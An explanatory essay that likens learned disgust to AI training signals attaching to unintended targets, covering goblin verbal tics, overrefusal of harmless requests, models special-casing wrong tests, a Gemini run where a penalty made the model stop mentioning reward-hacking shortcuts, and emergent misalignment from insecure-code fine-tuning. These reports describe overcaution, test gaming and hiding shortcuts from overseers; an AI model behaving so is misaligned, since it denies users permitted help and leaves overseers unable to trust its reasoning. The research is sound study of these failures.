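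Fraud has no smell, so disgust at a swindler would need another signal, most likely from other people. Stevenson, Oaten and colleagues (2010) showed disgusting things to children aged 2 to 16, first alone and then with a parent. They found evidence that parents pass disgust on to their children, and parents of young children displayed more disgust than parents of older children. A parent who grimaces at the mention of a cheat could supply the missing signal.

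### Teaching children to condemn harmless acts

Psychologists have tested whether disgust can teach children new moral views. Rottman and Kelemen (2012), in *Aliens behaving badly*, showed 64 seven-year-olds pictures of aliens doing 12 odd but harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a puddle. The children had to judge each act "wrong" or "OK".

One group of children sat in a room with a foul smell and heard that the aliens' acts were disgusting. A second group heard that the acts were unnatural and that the aliens were never meant to do them. A third group smelled the odour and heard that the acts were both gross and something the aliens were never meant to do. The third group called the acts wrong 65 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for children who heard only that the acts were boring. Answers in the first two groups were close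 to an even split.

A few minutes of teaching was therefore enough to make many children condemn something new and harmless. But the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the smell from the effect of the words. The children also condemned acts involving the aliens' bodies less often than acts that changed the aliens' surroundings (34 per cent against 54), which is surprising if disgust at bodies caused their judgements.

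Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, tested the words and the smell separately with another 120 seven-year-olds. Hearing that an act was disgusting multiplied the odds of a child calling it wrong by 2.9, which was no better than hearing that it was "angering" (3.1). The smell alone multiplied the odds by 1.9, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range for that figure is wide, from 0.8 to 4.5, so the experiment doesn't show that words work better than smells.

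The smell was also a poor training signal because it was in the room during every act. Under the update rule, a predictor would associate it with the room more than with any one alien habit. Rottman and colleagues similarly note that the words, unlike the smell, referred to particular acts. A better test would release the smell during some acts and not others.

In a second study, 30 children heard a reason for condemning each act, for example that it was harmful or unfair. They condemned about 7 of the 12 acts, compared with about 4.5 for children who had heard about disgust or anger. Children accepted reasons that made little sense about as readily as more fitting ones, for example that aliens who put sticks on their heads were being unfair. Some of the effect remained about three months later, when a different adult asked the questions, so the children probably weren't just agreeing with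 the first experimenter.

The children were often unaware of what had influenced them. When those who had heard that the acts were disgusting explained why they had judged them wrong, they mentioned disgust only about 6 per cent of the time. Many talked instead about harm or unfairness, which nobody had mentioned to them.

A later series of experiments is closer to the swindler case because it concerned fairness. Rottman et al. (2020) studied 248 children aged six to eight and found that brief, direct statements from an adult changed their views on how to share things. When the researchers matched stories and statements in content, both had effects that lasted several weeks. Appealing to the children's emotions worked no better than giving them reasons.

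These experiments show that children can quickly learn to condemn almost anything, even something as abstract as an unequal division. But the researchers recorded moral judgements, not nausea or the urge to withdraw, so the experiments don't show that disgust becomes attached to these things.

A learned predictor could still explain how the word "gross" might pass disgust on to a new act. If the word already triggers some disgust, that reaction could serve as the signal for learning about the act. Under the simple rule, a child who has both the act and the word in mind learns nothing, because the word already predicts the reaction and there is no error. But the child sees the act before hearing the word. Byrnes's predictors look ahead, comparing their guess at that moment with the reaction a moment later. The difference is an error, which can attach some disgust to the act.

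### How a reward reaches features nobody chose

In reinforcement learning, a language model gets much less information than a learned predictor, whose supervisor supplies the correct output. The model's reward covers a whole answer, perhaps hundreds of words long, without showing which parts were good. Training therefore strengthens everything in a high-scoring answer, including its layout, tone and opening words.

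Over many answers, most irrelevant features cancel out because they appear as often in bad answers as in good ones. Features that vary with the score do not cancel out. In a simple model where each feature adds its weight to the logarithm of an answer's relative probability, the average push on a feature's weight is

mean(r·x_i) − mean(r)·mean(x_i)

where r is the reward. This is the covariance between the feature and the reward, a measure of how far they rise and fall together.

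Suppose a chatbot writes four equally likely answers to a question. Two are accurate and score 1, and two are inaccurate and score 0. If both accurate answers use bullet points and the others don't, the push on accuracy is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the push on bullet points is the same. If bullet points appear in one accurate and one inaccurate answer, the push on them is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. A feature that appears in all four answers also gets no push, because it doesn't vary.

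The feature that a reward strengthens could also be abstract, such as sounding cautious or agreeing with the user. Pretraining has already given the model ways to represent many such ideas. A reward can strengthen one of them without developers having to find it inside the model, just as genes wouldn't have to specify where the brain represents the idea of an outsider. Developers may therefore strengthen an idea without realising it.

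### Three routes to an unintended target

A training signal can reach an unintended target because features occur together in the data, the signal contains errors, or several behaviours share a representation (a pattern of activity in the brain or model that stands for something).

The villagers and their traders are an example of features that occur together. The signal is right every time, but the experiences don't show which feature it concerns. Two examples from AI are the coin that was always at the end of the level and the correct answer that was always option A.

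More varied cases do not correct errors in the signal itself. Suppose the villagers meet bad fish and outsiders on separate occasions, but their innate detector wrongly fires at one healthy outsider in five. The weight for outsiders will settle around 0.2, which accurately predicts the faulty signal. Further experience will make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. A reward model that gives extra points for long answers creates the same problem.

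A shared representation can carry a reaction to something that never appeared in training. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes someone who has learned to cringe when a punch to the stomach is coming. Seeing another person about to be punched activates some of the same ideas, so it produces a weaker cringe. Disgust could spread to fraud in the same way. Suppose a person learns disgust from rotten meat alone, and the brain represents the meat by two features, "rotten smell" and "something to reject", which each get a weight of 0.5. If the brain also represents fraud as something to reject, fraud will trigger half the reaction, though nobody has ever paired it with a smell or a grimace. To prevent this, training would have to include cases of fraud where the signal is absent, or change how the brain represents fraud.

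A shared representation could also have caused the model to refuse the Python question, as could faulty scoring or a lack of harmless training requests containing "kill". If training strengthened a general tendency to refuse, the model might still refuse the question when it is reworded without "kill", and it should also refuse more requests that have little in common with the training examples. More than one of these causes could affect the same model.

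### Where the simple rule fails

The rule gives each feature its own weight and adds the results, so it can't learn that a combination matters. Killing a neighbour is harmful, but killing a mosquito, photographing a neighbour and photographing a mosquito are harmless. No set of weights for "kill", "photograph", "neighbour" and "mosquito" gives an output of 1 for killing a neighbour and 0 for the other three requests. If all four requests are equally common and the learning rate is small, the rule settles near 0.75 for killing a neighbour and 0.25 for both killing a mosquito and photographing a neighbour. A large network can learn the combination and get all four right, so in this respect the rule predicts more misplaced reactions than a network needs to have.

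In other respects, the simple rule may predict too few effects on other responses. Under that rule, a weight changes only when its own feature is present. But a network develops its features during training rather than starting with a fixed list, and the same weights help to produce many of them, so a change that improves one response can alter others that seem unrelated.

Another difference is that the villagers' weights began at 0, while a model entering fine-tuning has already learned a great deal about how words and ideas go together. A few examples may be enough to activate a pattern of behaviour that pretraining had already built, which the steady climb from 0.25 to 0.5 doesn't capture. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces the answers it learns from, so once it starts to use more bullet points, more of its scored answers will contain them. It can't earn a reward for a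 kind of answer it never tries.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes language models and brain-like learners as profoundly different classes of algorithm and warns against drawing conclusions about one from the other. The update rule gives a reason to look for misplaced reactions in both, but only measurements of language models can establish how large those reactions are there and how far they extend.

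## Have AI training signals attached to things nobody meant to reward?

Language models' training signals have attached to unintended targets, both in experiments and in widely used products. Some of the effects are trivial, like a habit of mentioning goblins, while others make a model much less useful. The cases differ in how the signal reached the wrong target and in how closely they resemble disgust.

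### A reward that led to goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers and asked colleagues to count those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors.

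This seemed harmless, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

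The instruction explains part of the difference, since a model told to be playful may write about goblins without any reward for it. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. If the reward had nothing to do with creatures, the figure should have been roughly 50 per cent.

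OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors. The comparison doesn't show why answers with these metaphors scored well. The scoring may have mistakenly rewarded the word "goblin" itself, or it may have correctly rewarded playful answers, which happened to use the word more often. Replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word and rescoring the same answers would help to show which.

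In either case, the habit could strengthen itself. In the simple model of reinforcement learning, the push on a feature is its covariance with the reward. For a feature that is either present or absent, this equals p(1 − p)d, where p is the share of answers that contain it and d is how many more points those answers score, on average, than the others. If goblins appear in 1 answer in 100, the push is about 0.01d. If they appear in 1 in 10, it is 0.09d, so a habit like this can go unnoticed for a long time and then grow quickly, even though the reward hasn't changed.

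OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when its model had the Nerdy instruction, yet goblins also spread to ordinary answers. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. The simple model would also produce this pattern, because adding a fixed amount to a word's weight multiplies the odds of that word by the same factor everywhere. An increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, whether the word starts in one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand. To keep the habit within the Nerdy personality, OpenAI's model would have had to learn the combination "goblins only when Nerdy". The reward scored only Nerdy answers, so it could not discourage goblins elsewhere.

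The model's own writing then helped to spread the habit. OpenAI describes this as a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces goblins even more readily.

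A model can learn to mention goblins from fine-tuning examples, even without the reward that first encouraged the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

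OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them from its training data. It also gave GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, an instruction to suppress them.

OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence that this reward caused the goblins in other answers is strong but circumstantial. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more systematic, formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

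The goblin metaphors clearly show a signal attaching to something nobody meant to reward, but they have little in common with disgust's false alarms, which are a side effect of protection from disease. The metaphors have no protective function. The loop is more like the way disgust passes between people. If villagers have come to grimace at outsiders, their children can copy the grimace without ever smelling bad fish. GPT-5.5 could likewise have learned to use goblin metaphors from examples that earlier models had written.

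### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Overrefusal is much closer to a false alarm. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests, but most of the words in those requests are harmless. Someone who wants help with a fake testimonial video may write "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to refuse requests that contain both phrases. Such examples don't show which part of the request matters, just as the villagers who always met outsiders and bad fish together couldn't tell which of the two mattered.

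*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harmless parts of training requests come to cause refusals. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to remove the harm from each request and leave the rest. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

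GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request in three versions, each further from the original than the last. The furthest version of the filing-cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

The researchers put these requests to a version of Llama 3, an open model, that refused very little at first. They trained one copy only on refusals and another on a mixture of refusals (weighted 0.2) and ordinary questions with helpful answers (weighted 0.8). The table shows how often each refused the harmless requests.

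| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Any details may be missing | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The copy that saw only refusals learned to refuse almost everything. After the mixed training, rewording a request made almost no difference to how often the model refused, so it was not simply reacting to particular words. It refused less often when details such as the filing cabinet were removed, which suggests that the reaction had attached to the content of the requests. It still refused even the most remote versions 45 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before training.

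A second model, Llama 2, showed a similar decline after slightly different training, refusing 66.94 per cent of the closest requests and 31.73 per cent of the most remote. Part of this decline existed before training, when the model refused 22 per cent of the closest requests and only 3 per cent of the most remote.

Refusal also seems to spread through shared representations. Xue and colleagues compared Llama 2's internal representations of harmless user questions with those of the stripped-down training requests. The representations were closer to those of the training requests for questions the model refused than for questions it answered.

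*Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimated more directly how much training on one request changes the response to another. The change in the chance of refusing the second request is roughly proportional to K, a measure of similarity between the two. K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that only sounded harmful, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. It stayed high throughout training, so learning to refuse the harmful requests kept making the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones too. In the early and middle parts of training, the probability of refusal reached about 10 per cent even for a question about how hurricanes form.

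The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless questions. *Refuse without Refusal* describes experiments in which Llama 3.1 was trained on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. When the refusals contained both a stock apology and a reason, the model answered 39 per cent of the harmless questions in one test, and it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they contained the reason alone, it answered 71 per cent. Removing the apology left the share of harmful requests it answered at 2 per cent on one test and raised it from 2 to 6 per cent on another.

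It also helped if the reason named the harmful act. A model that had learned from statements like "counterfeiting money is illegal" answered 80 per cent of the harmless questions, compared with 66 per cent for one whose reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior". A likely explanation is that a reason that names counterfeiting indicates which part of the request is harmful, whereas a stock apology is the same for every harmful request.

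### Repairing refusals with matched examples

In the village example, the villagers will correct their reaction to outsiders by meeting some who have no bad fish, not by eating more fresh bread at home. The same reasoning suggests that a model needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, and that unrelated examples may help little, however many there are.

Xue and colleagues tested this by turning their harmless versions of the training requests into 248 examples with helpful answers. They compared these with about 22,000 general examples from a standard collection. The table shows how often Llama 3 refused harmless questions in five tests, rounded to whole numbers.

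| Type of question | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user questions | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Difficult requests that only sound harmful | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| School mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database programming | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The 248 matched examples worked far better than a collection almost ninety times as large. In Xue and colleagues' figures for Llama 3, refusals remained above their original level in all five tests, although they write that their method brought refusals below that level. They counted refusals by looking for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so an answer that apologises and then helps can be counted as a refusal.

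Much of the effect depended on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful requests. When the researchers used less similar rewordings as the harmless examples, refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21 per cent to 55 and then 60 per cent.

The repair also let through more harmful requests. On one test, the model answered about 8 per cent of them after training with the matched examples, compared with 1 per cent after training with the general ones (and 86 per cent before either). The model may have been refusing some real burglary requests because of harmless details such as the filing cabinet, and stopped refusing them when it learned to ignore such details.

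The very high refusal rates also reflect this particular training method. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trained three other open models on a broadly similar mixture of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, and those models refused somewhat more than 20 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Both studies found overrefusal, but its rate depends heavily on how developers train the model.

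### When false alarms buy safety

Overrefusal resembles disgust's false alarms. In both cases, a defence against something dangerous also reacts to harmless things with similar cues. Models make this mistake more often when a harmless request is similar to a dangerous one. Making a model less cautious can also weaken its protection, as Nesse's smoke detector principle predicts.

But the principle doesn't justify every false alarm. Refusing 96 per cent of school mathematics problems prevents almost no harm, however harmful it would be to answer a dangerous request.

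The models that refuse most are not always the safest. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often the models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers. On a test of requests that sound harmful, one version of Qwen 2.5 refused 0.8 per cent of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16 per cent of the toxic ones. For Airavata, the figures were 40.7 and 11.7 per cent.

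This is consistent with the smoke detector principle, because the number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how well someone can tell danger from safety. Qwen was apparently much better than Airavata at telling harmful requests from safe ones, so it raised fewer false alarms and gave fewer harmful answers. Developers can therefore reduce false alarms by making the model better at this distinction, instead of accepting more harmful answers.

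Some of the mistakes involve groups of people. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier version of Llama refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. The audit didn't examine the training data, but other researchers have found that programs for detecting toxic language often treat the names of groups as signs of toxicity because their training data is unbalanced. If these words appeared mainly in hateful requests in Llama's training data, its refusals would be the same mistake as the villagers' reaction to outsiders. Unlike the villagers' reaction, though, the refusals probably came from an effort to protect the group.

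Overrefusal closely resembles ordinary disgust, but not moral disgust. A request for a legal way to open a filing cabinet shares most of its content with a request to break into one, much as a harmless food may look or smell like a spoiled one. Overrefusal is therefore good evidence that a trained defence misfires on cases similar to its intended targets, but it doesn't show that the defence can attach to things as different from those targets as fraud is from rotten meat.

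### Correct answers that taught the wrong lesson

Even if all the refusals in Xue and colleagues' training data were correct, the model would still refuse too much, because the harmless test requests differed from the harmful ones in training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by testing a model on new problems of exactly the same kind as those in its training. The model cheated more, even though they had trained it only on honest solutions.

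Each problem required GPT-4o-mini to write a short program and came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a program that finds the smallest of three numbers might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program would fail this test. To pass it, the model would have to cheat by writing a special rule for those three numbers.

The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special rules, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then discarded all the cheating answers, using another model as a judge and checking the results by hand. This left 146 examples with honest programs. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction to pass the tests removed.

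Removing the instruction from the training examples made the model cheat more than it had before training. In a control group that kept the instruction, the model cheated less than before, as one would expect given the honest answers it trained on.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In one example, it considered adding a special rule to get around the wrong test, then decided to write the correct program first. Training on that example reinforced both writing the correct program and thinking about cheating. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, whereas training with it could teach the model to do so when told to.

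The signal attached to an unintended feature because that feature occurred together with the intended one in the training examples. Every label was correct for the final program, but the model learned to imitate the whole text.

Azarbal and colleagues considered another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a similar model even if the text doesn't seem to express it. That effect should be weak in a different model, so they trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But all of them cheated more than they did after training with the instruction left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

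Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only with these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they agree that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. They also think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The experiment was unusual in removing the instruction that had produced the reasoning.

The result's implications for rewards in general are more open to dispute. Alex Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, argues that training strengthens the internal processes that led to an answer, so it matters both whether a model behaved well and why. A reader objected that these processes may differ from the reasoning a model writes down. Training makes the same text more likely by whatever change to the weights is easiest, which need not strengthen the process that produced it. The experiment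 supports the narrower point that rewarding good answers can also strengthen bad reasoning written beside them.

The model learned much as in the village example, where a correct signal also taught the wrong lesson. The result is less like disgust, because the model became more likely to take a forbidden shortcut, while a false alarm from disgust makes someone avoid a harmless thing. The study also differs from work on how training on narrow misconduct can lead to broad misconduct, because the model's training answers contained no misconduct.

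### A penalty that hid shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. Penalising thoughts about cheating may seem like an obvious remedy if such thoughts can lead to cheating, but Google had not intended to do so.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which was not part of any released model, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who looked only at the reasoning might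 have concluded that the penalty was working.

In a comparable run, after Google had kept the reasoning out of the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which may have become more common for other reasons. The figures give no sign that the penalty reduced them.

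The error was in the training signal, which penalised the model for writing about shortcuts when Google wanted it to take fewer of them. At the start of training, the model mentioned almost 89 per cent of the shortcuts it took, so it could avoid the penalty by taking fewer or by just mentioning fewer. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

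This case has the least in common with disgust's false alarms, because the problem was danger that went unnoticed. Disgust can also miss danger, since it relies on cues such as smell, and a trader might hide the smell of bad fish with spices. But unlike the villagers' disgust, which doesn't change the fish, Google's penalty changed the model that was producing the warning signs, and so made the remaining shortcuts harder to see.

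## How far does a narrow lesson spread?

Disgust can spread to a harmless object because of what it has touched or what it looks like. The psychologists Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin describe both kinds of spread in their chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (Rosengren, Johnson and Harris, 2000), using two principles that anthropologists first identified in magical rituals. Under the law of contagion, an object takes on the qualities of whatever it has touched and keeps them after contact ends. Under the law of similarity, things that look alike share deeper properties. Many educated adults react as if both laws were true, though few would defend either.

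### Contact and resemblance

Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff tested contagion in 1986 with a dead cockroach. Participants rated some juice, watched an experimenter dip the cockroach in it, and rated the juice again. The experimenter had told them that the cockroach was sterile and safe. Charts in the online textbook chapter *Chapter 10: Disgust* show the average rating falling from about 120 to about 20 on a scale of 0 to 200. Dipping a plastic birthday candle in the juice left the rating at about 120, so people weren't just objecting to having something put in their drink.

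The researchers tested similarity by giving participants a square piece of chocolate fudge and then offering them more of the same fudge in a new shape. Fudge shaped like a disc or muffin scored about 140, and fudge shaped like dog faeces scored about 100. The faeces shape put people off even though they knew it was fudge.

Nemeroff and Rozin connect similarity with generalization. The same thing rarely looks identical from one moment to the next, so an animal that didn't treat similar things alike could learn very little. Contagion depends on a thing's history rather than its appearance, since juice looks the same after a cockroach has been in it. Very little contact is enough to make people feel that something is contaminated. They are reluctant to drink juice containing a thousandth of a lethal dose of cyanide, although that amount is harmless.

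Correct information doesn't always remove an aversion. In another experiment, people were reluctant to drink sugar water made with sugar from a bottle labelled as cyanide, even though they had watched the sugar go in and had attached the label themselves. Labelling the bottle as *not* cyanide and *not* poison also put people off.

### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Language models sometimes generalize a lesson far beyond its subject. The spread of goblin metaphors was a harmless example. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original experiment worked.

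Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6 per cent is the better guide to the model's general behaviour. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

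Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, to check whether fine-tuning on any code would have this effect. The other kept the insecure replies but had the user ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The control with legitimate requests is the more informative one, because the model learned to produce the same code. If the flawed code itself had caused the model to praise dictators, the reason for the request shouldn't have mattered. Betley and colleagues suggest that the explanation for the reply matters. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who gives a teacher the flawed example they asked for is being helpful. What the model generalizes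 therefore seems to depend on what the act implies about whoever performs it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits the update rule from the village example. When the request already makes insecure code likely, the reply is less surprising (a smaller error, in the rule's terms), so there is less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The model can still pick up the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

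Harmless acts can also have this effect. Tan and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some broad misalignment, while training it to express popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the model somehow treats the odd replies as a sign of malice. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a model could treat almost any training example as a sign of malice.

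Later experiments suggest that the legitimate-request control can also produce some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same dataset and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning a class and legitimate purposes, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. The reworded questions also stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors, but this didn't prevent the misaligned answers, much as the "not poison" label failed to reassure people about the sugar.

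In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found no benefit from the legitimate requests. Models trained on the original data gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the version with legitimate requests. The first training step did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the insecure code was unrequested. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both datasets shared, and it had disappeared from the models' answers by the end of training.

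### Features for a kind of character

When a lesson spreads from code to politics, something in the model must connect the two. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this connection inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect didn't depend on code by training models on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

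The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features. From the features that became more active after training on bad advice, they picked 1,000 candidates. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they "steered" the model by adding a feature's pattern to its internal activity while it wrote an answer.

Ten features had the strongest effects. The top one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text where morally dubious characters speak. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models improved their answers. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

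The proposed mechanism starts in pretraining, when a model learns to continue text by all sorts of people, including villains and cynics. It learns to represent what kind of person is speaking because that helps predict what comes next. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can then make that advice more likely by strengthening the features for a character who would give it. The same character would also recommend robbing a bank, so the change affects answers on other subjects.

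This would be another case of spread through a shared representation. Wang and colleagues found further support for it in reinforcement learning, where rewarding bad advice also caused broad misalignment. A reward carries too little information to describe a new character in detail, which suggests that the model already had one. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

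Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. Steering a normal model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that removing such stories would prevent the effect.

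Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any bad training. He gave an ordinary model the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity should reflect the speaker's described character. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

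Adding this pattern to a model that had never received bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to 0, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. The pattern was therefore needed for learning anything from those examples, so the experiment does not show that it is responsible only for the spread of misalignment.

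### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

Having a ready-made character doesn't fully explain the result, because a model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine and fit its training examples just as well. In "Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard", Soligo and colleagues found that models reach the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by the solution's efficiency and stability (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

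The simple update rule shows how a broad solution can have this advantage. Suppose a model learns to give bad medical advice using two features. One feature represents a reckless speaker, has a strength of 2, and could affect answers on any subject. The other represents medical questions and has a strength of 1. The output must reach 1, and both weights start at 0.

Each weight grows in proportion to its feature's strength, so the weight for the reckless speaker is always twice the weight for medical questions. They stop growing at 0.4 and 0.2, because the output is then 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. On a question about money, a subject that was never in the training data, only the reckless speaker feature contributes. The output is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so four-fifths of the lesson has spread to the new subject.

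The broad feature, the reckless speaker, gets most of the weight because a small change in its weight has a large effect on the output. On its own, it would need a weight of only 0.5 to produce the full output, whereas the medical feature would need a weight of 1. The training data also has no examples that penalize the broad solution. If the data included sensible answers about money, the broad feature's weight would fall towards 0 and the medical feature's weight would rise towards 1.

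Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice. They wanted to see whether any schedule would teach a narrower lesson, so that the model learned the advice equally well with less misalignment elsewhere. They found no meaningful case of this. But they only changed the schedule, so a narrower solution could still exist that these changes were too mild to reach.

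Training for less time may limit the spread. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learned the intended task before they became broadly misaligned, and that stopping training then preserved over 90 per cent of their task performance. It also found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

### Whether the spread follows resemblance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad training doesn't give a model an entirely new character. If it did, the model should misbehave about as much on one subject as on another. Before fine-tuning a model, they took 822 real questions that a chatbot could answer in a harmful way and measured how far each one was from the training data in the model's internal representation. They then trained the model on bad advice or insecure code and scored how harmful its answers were.

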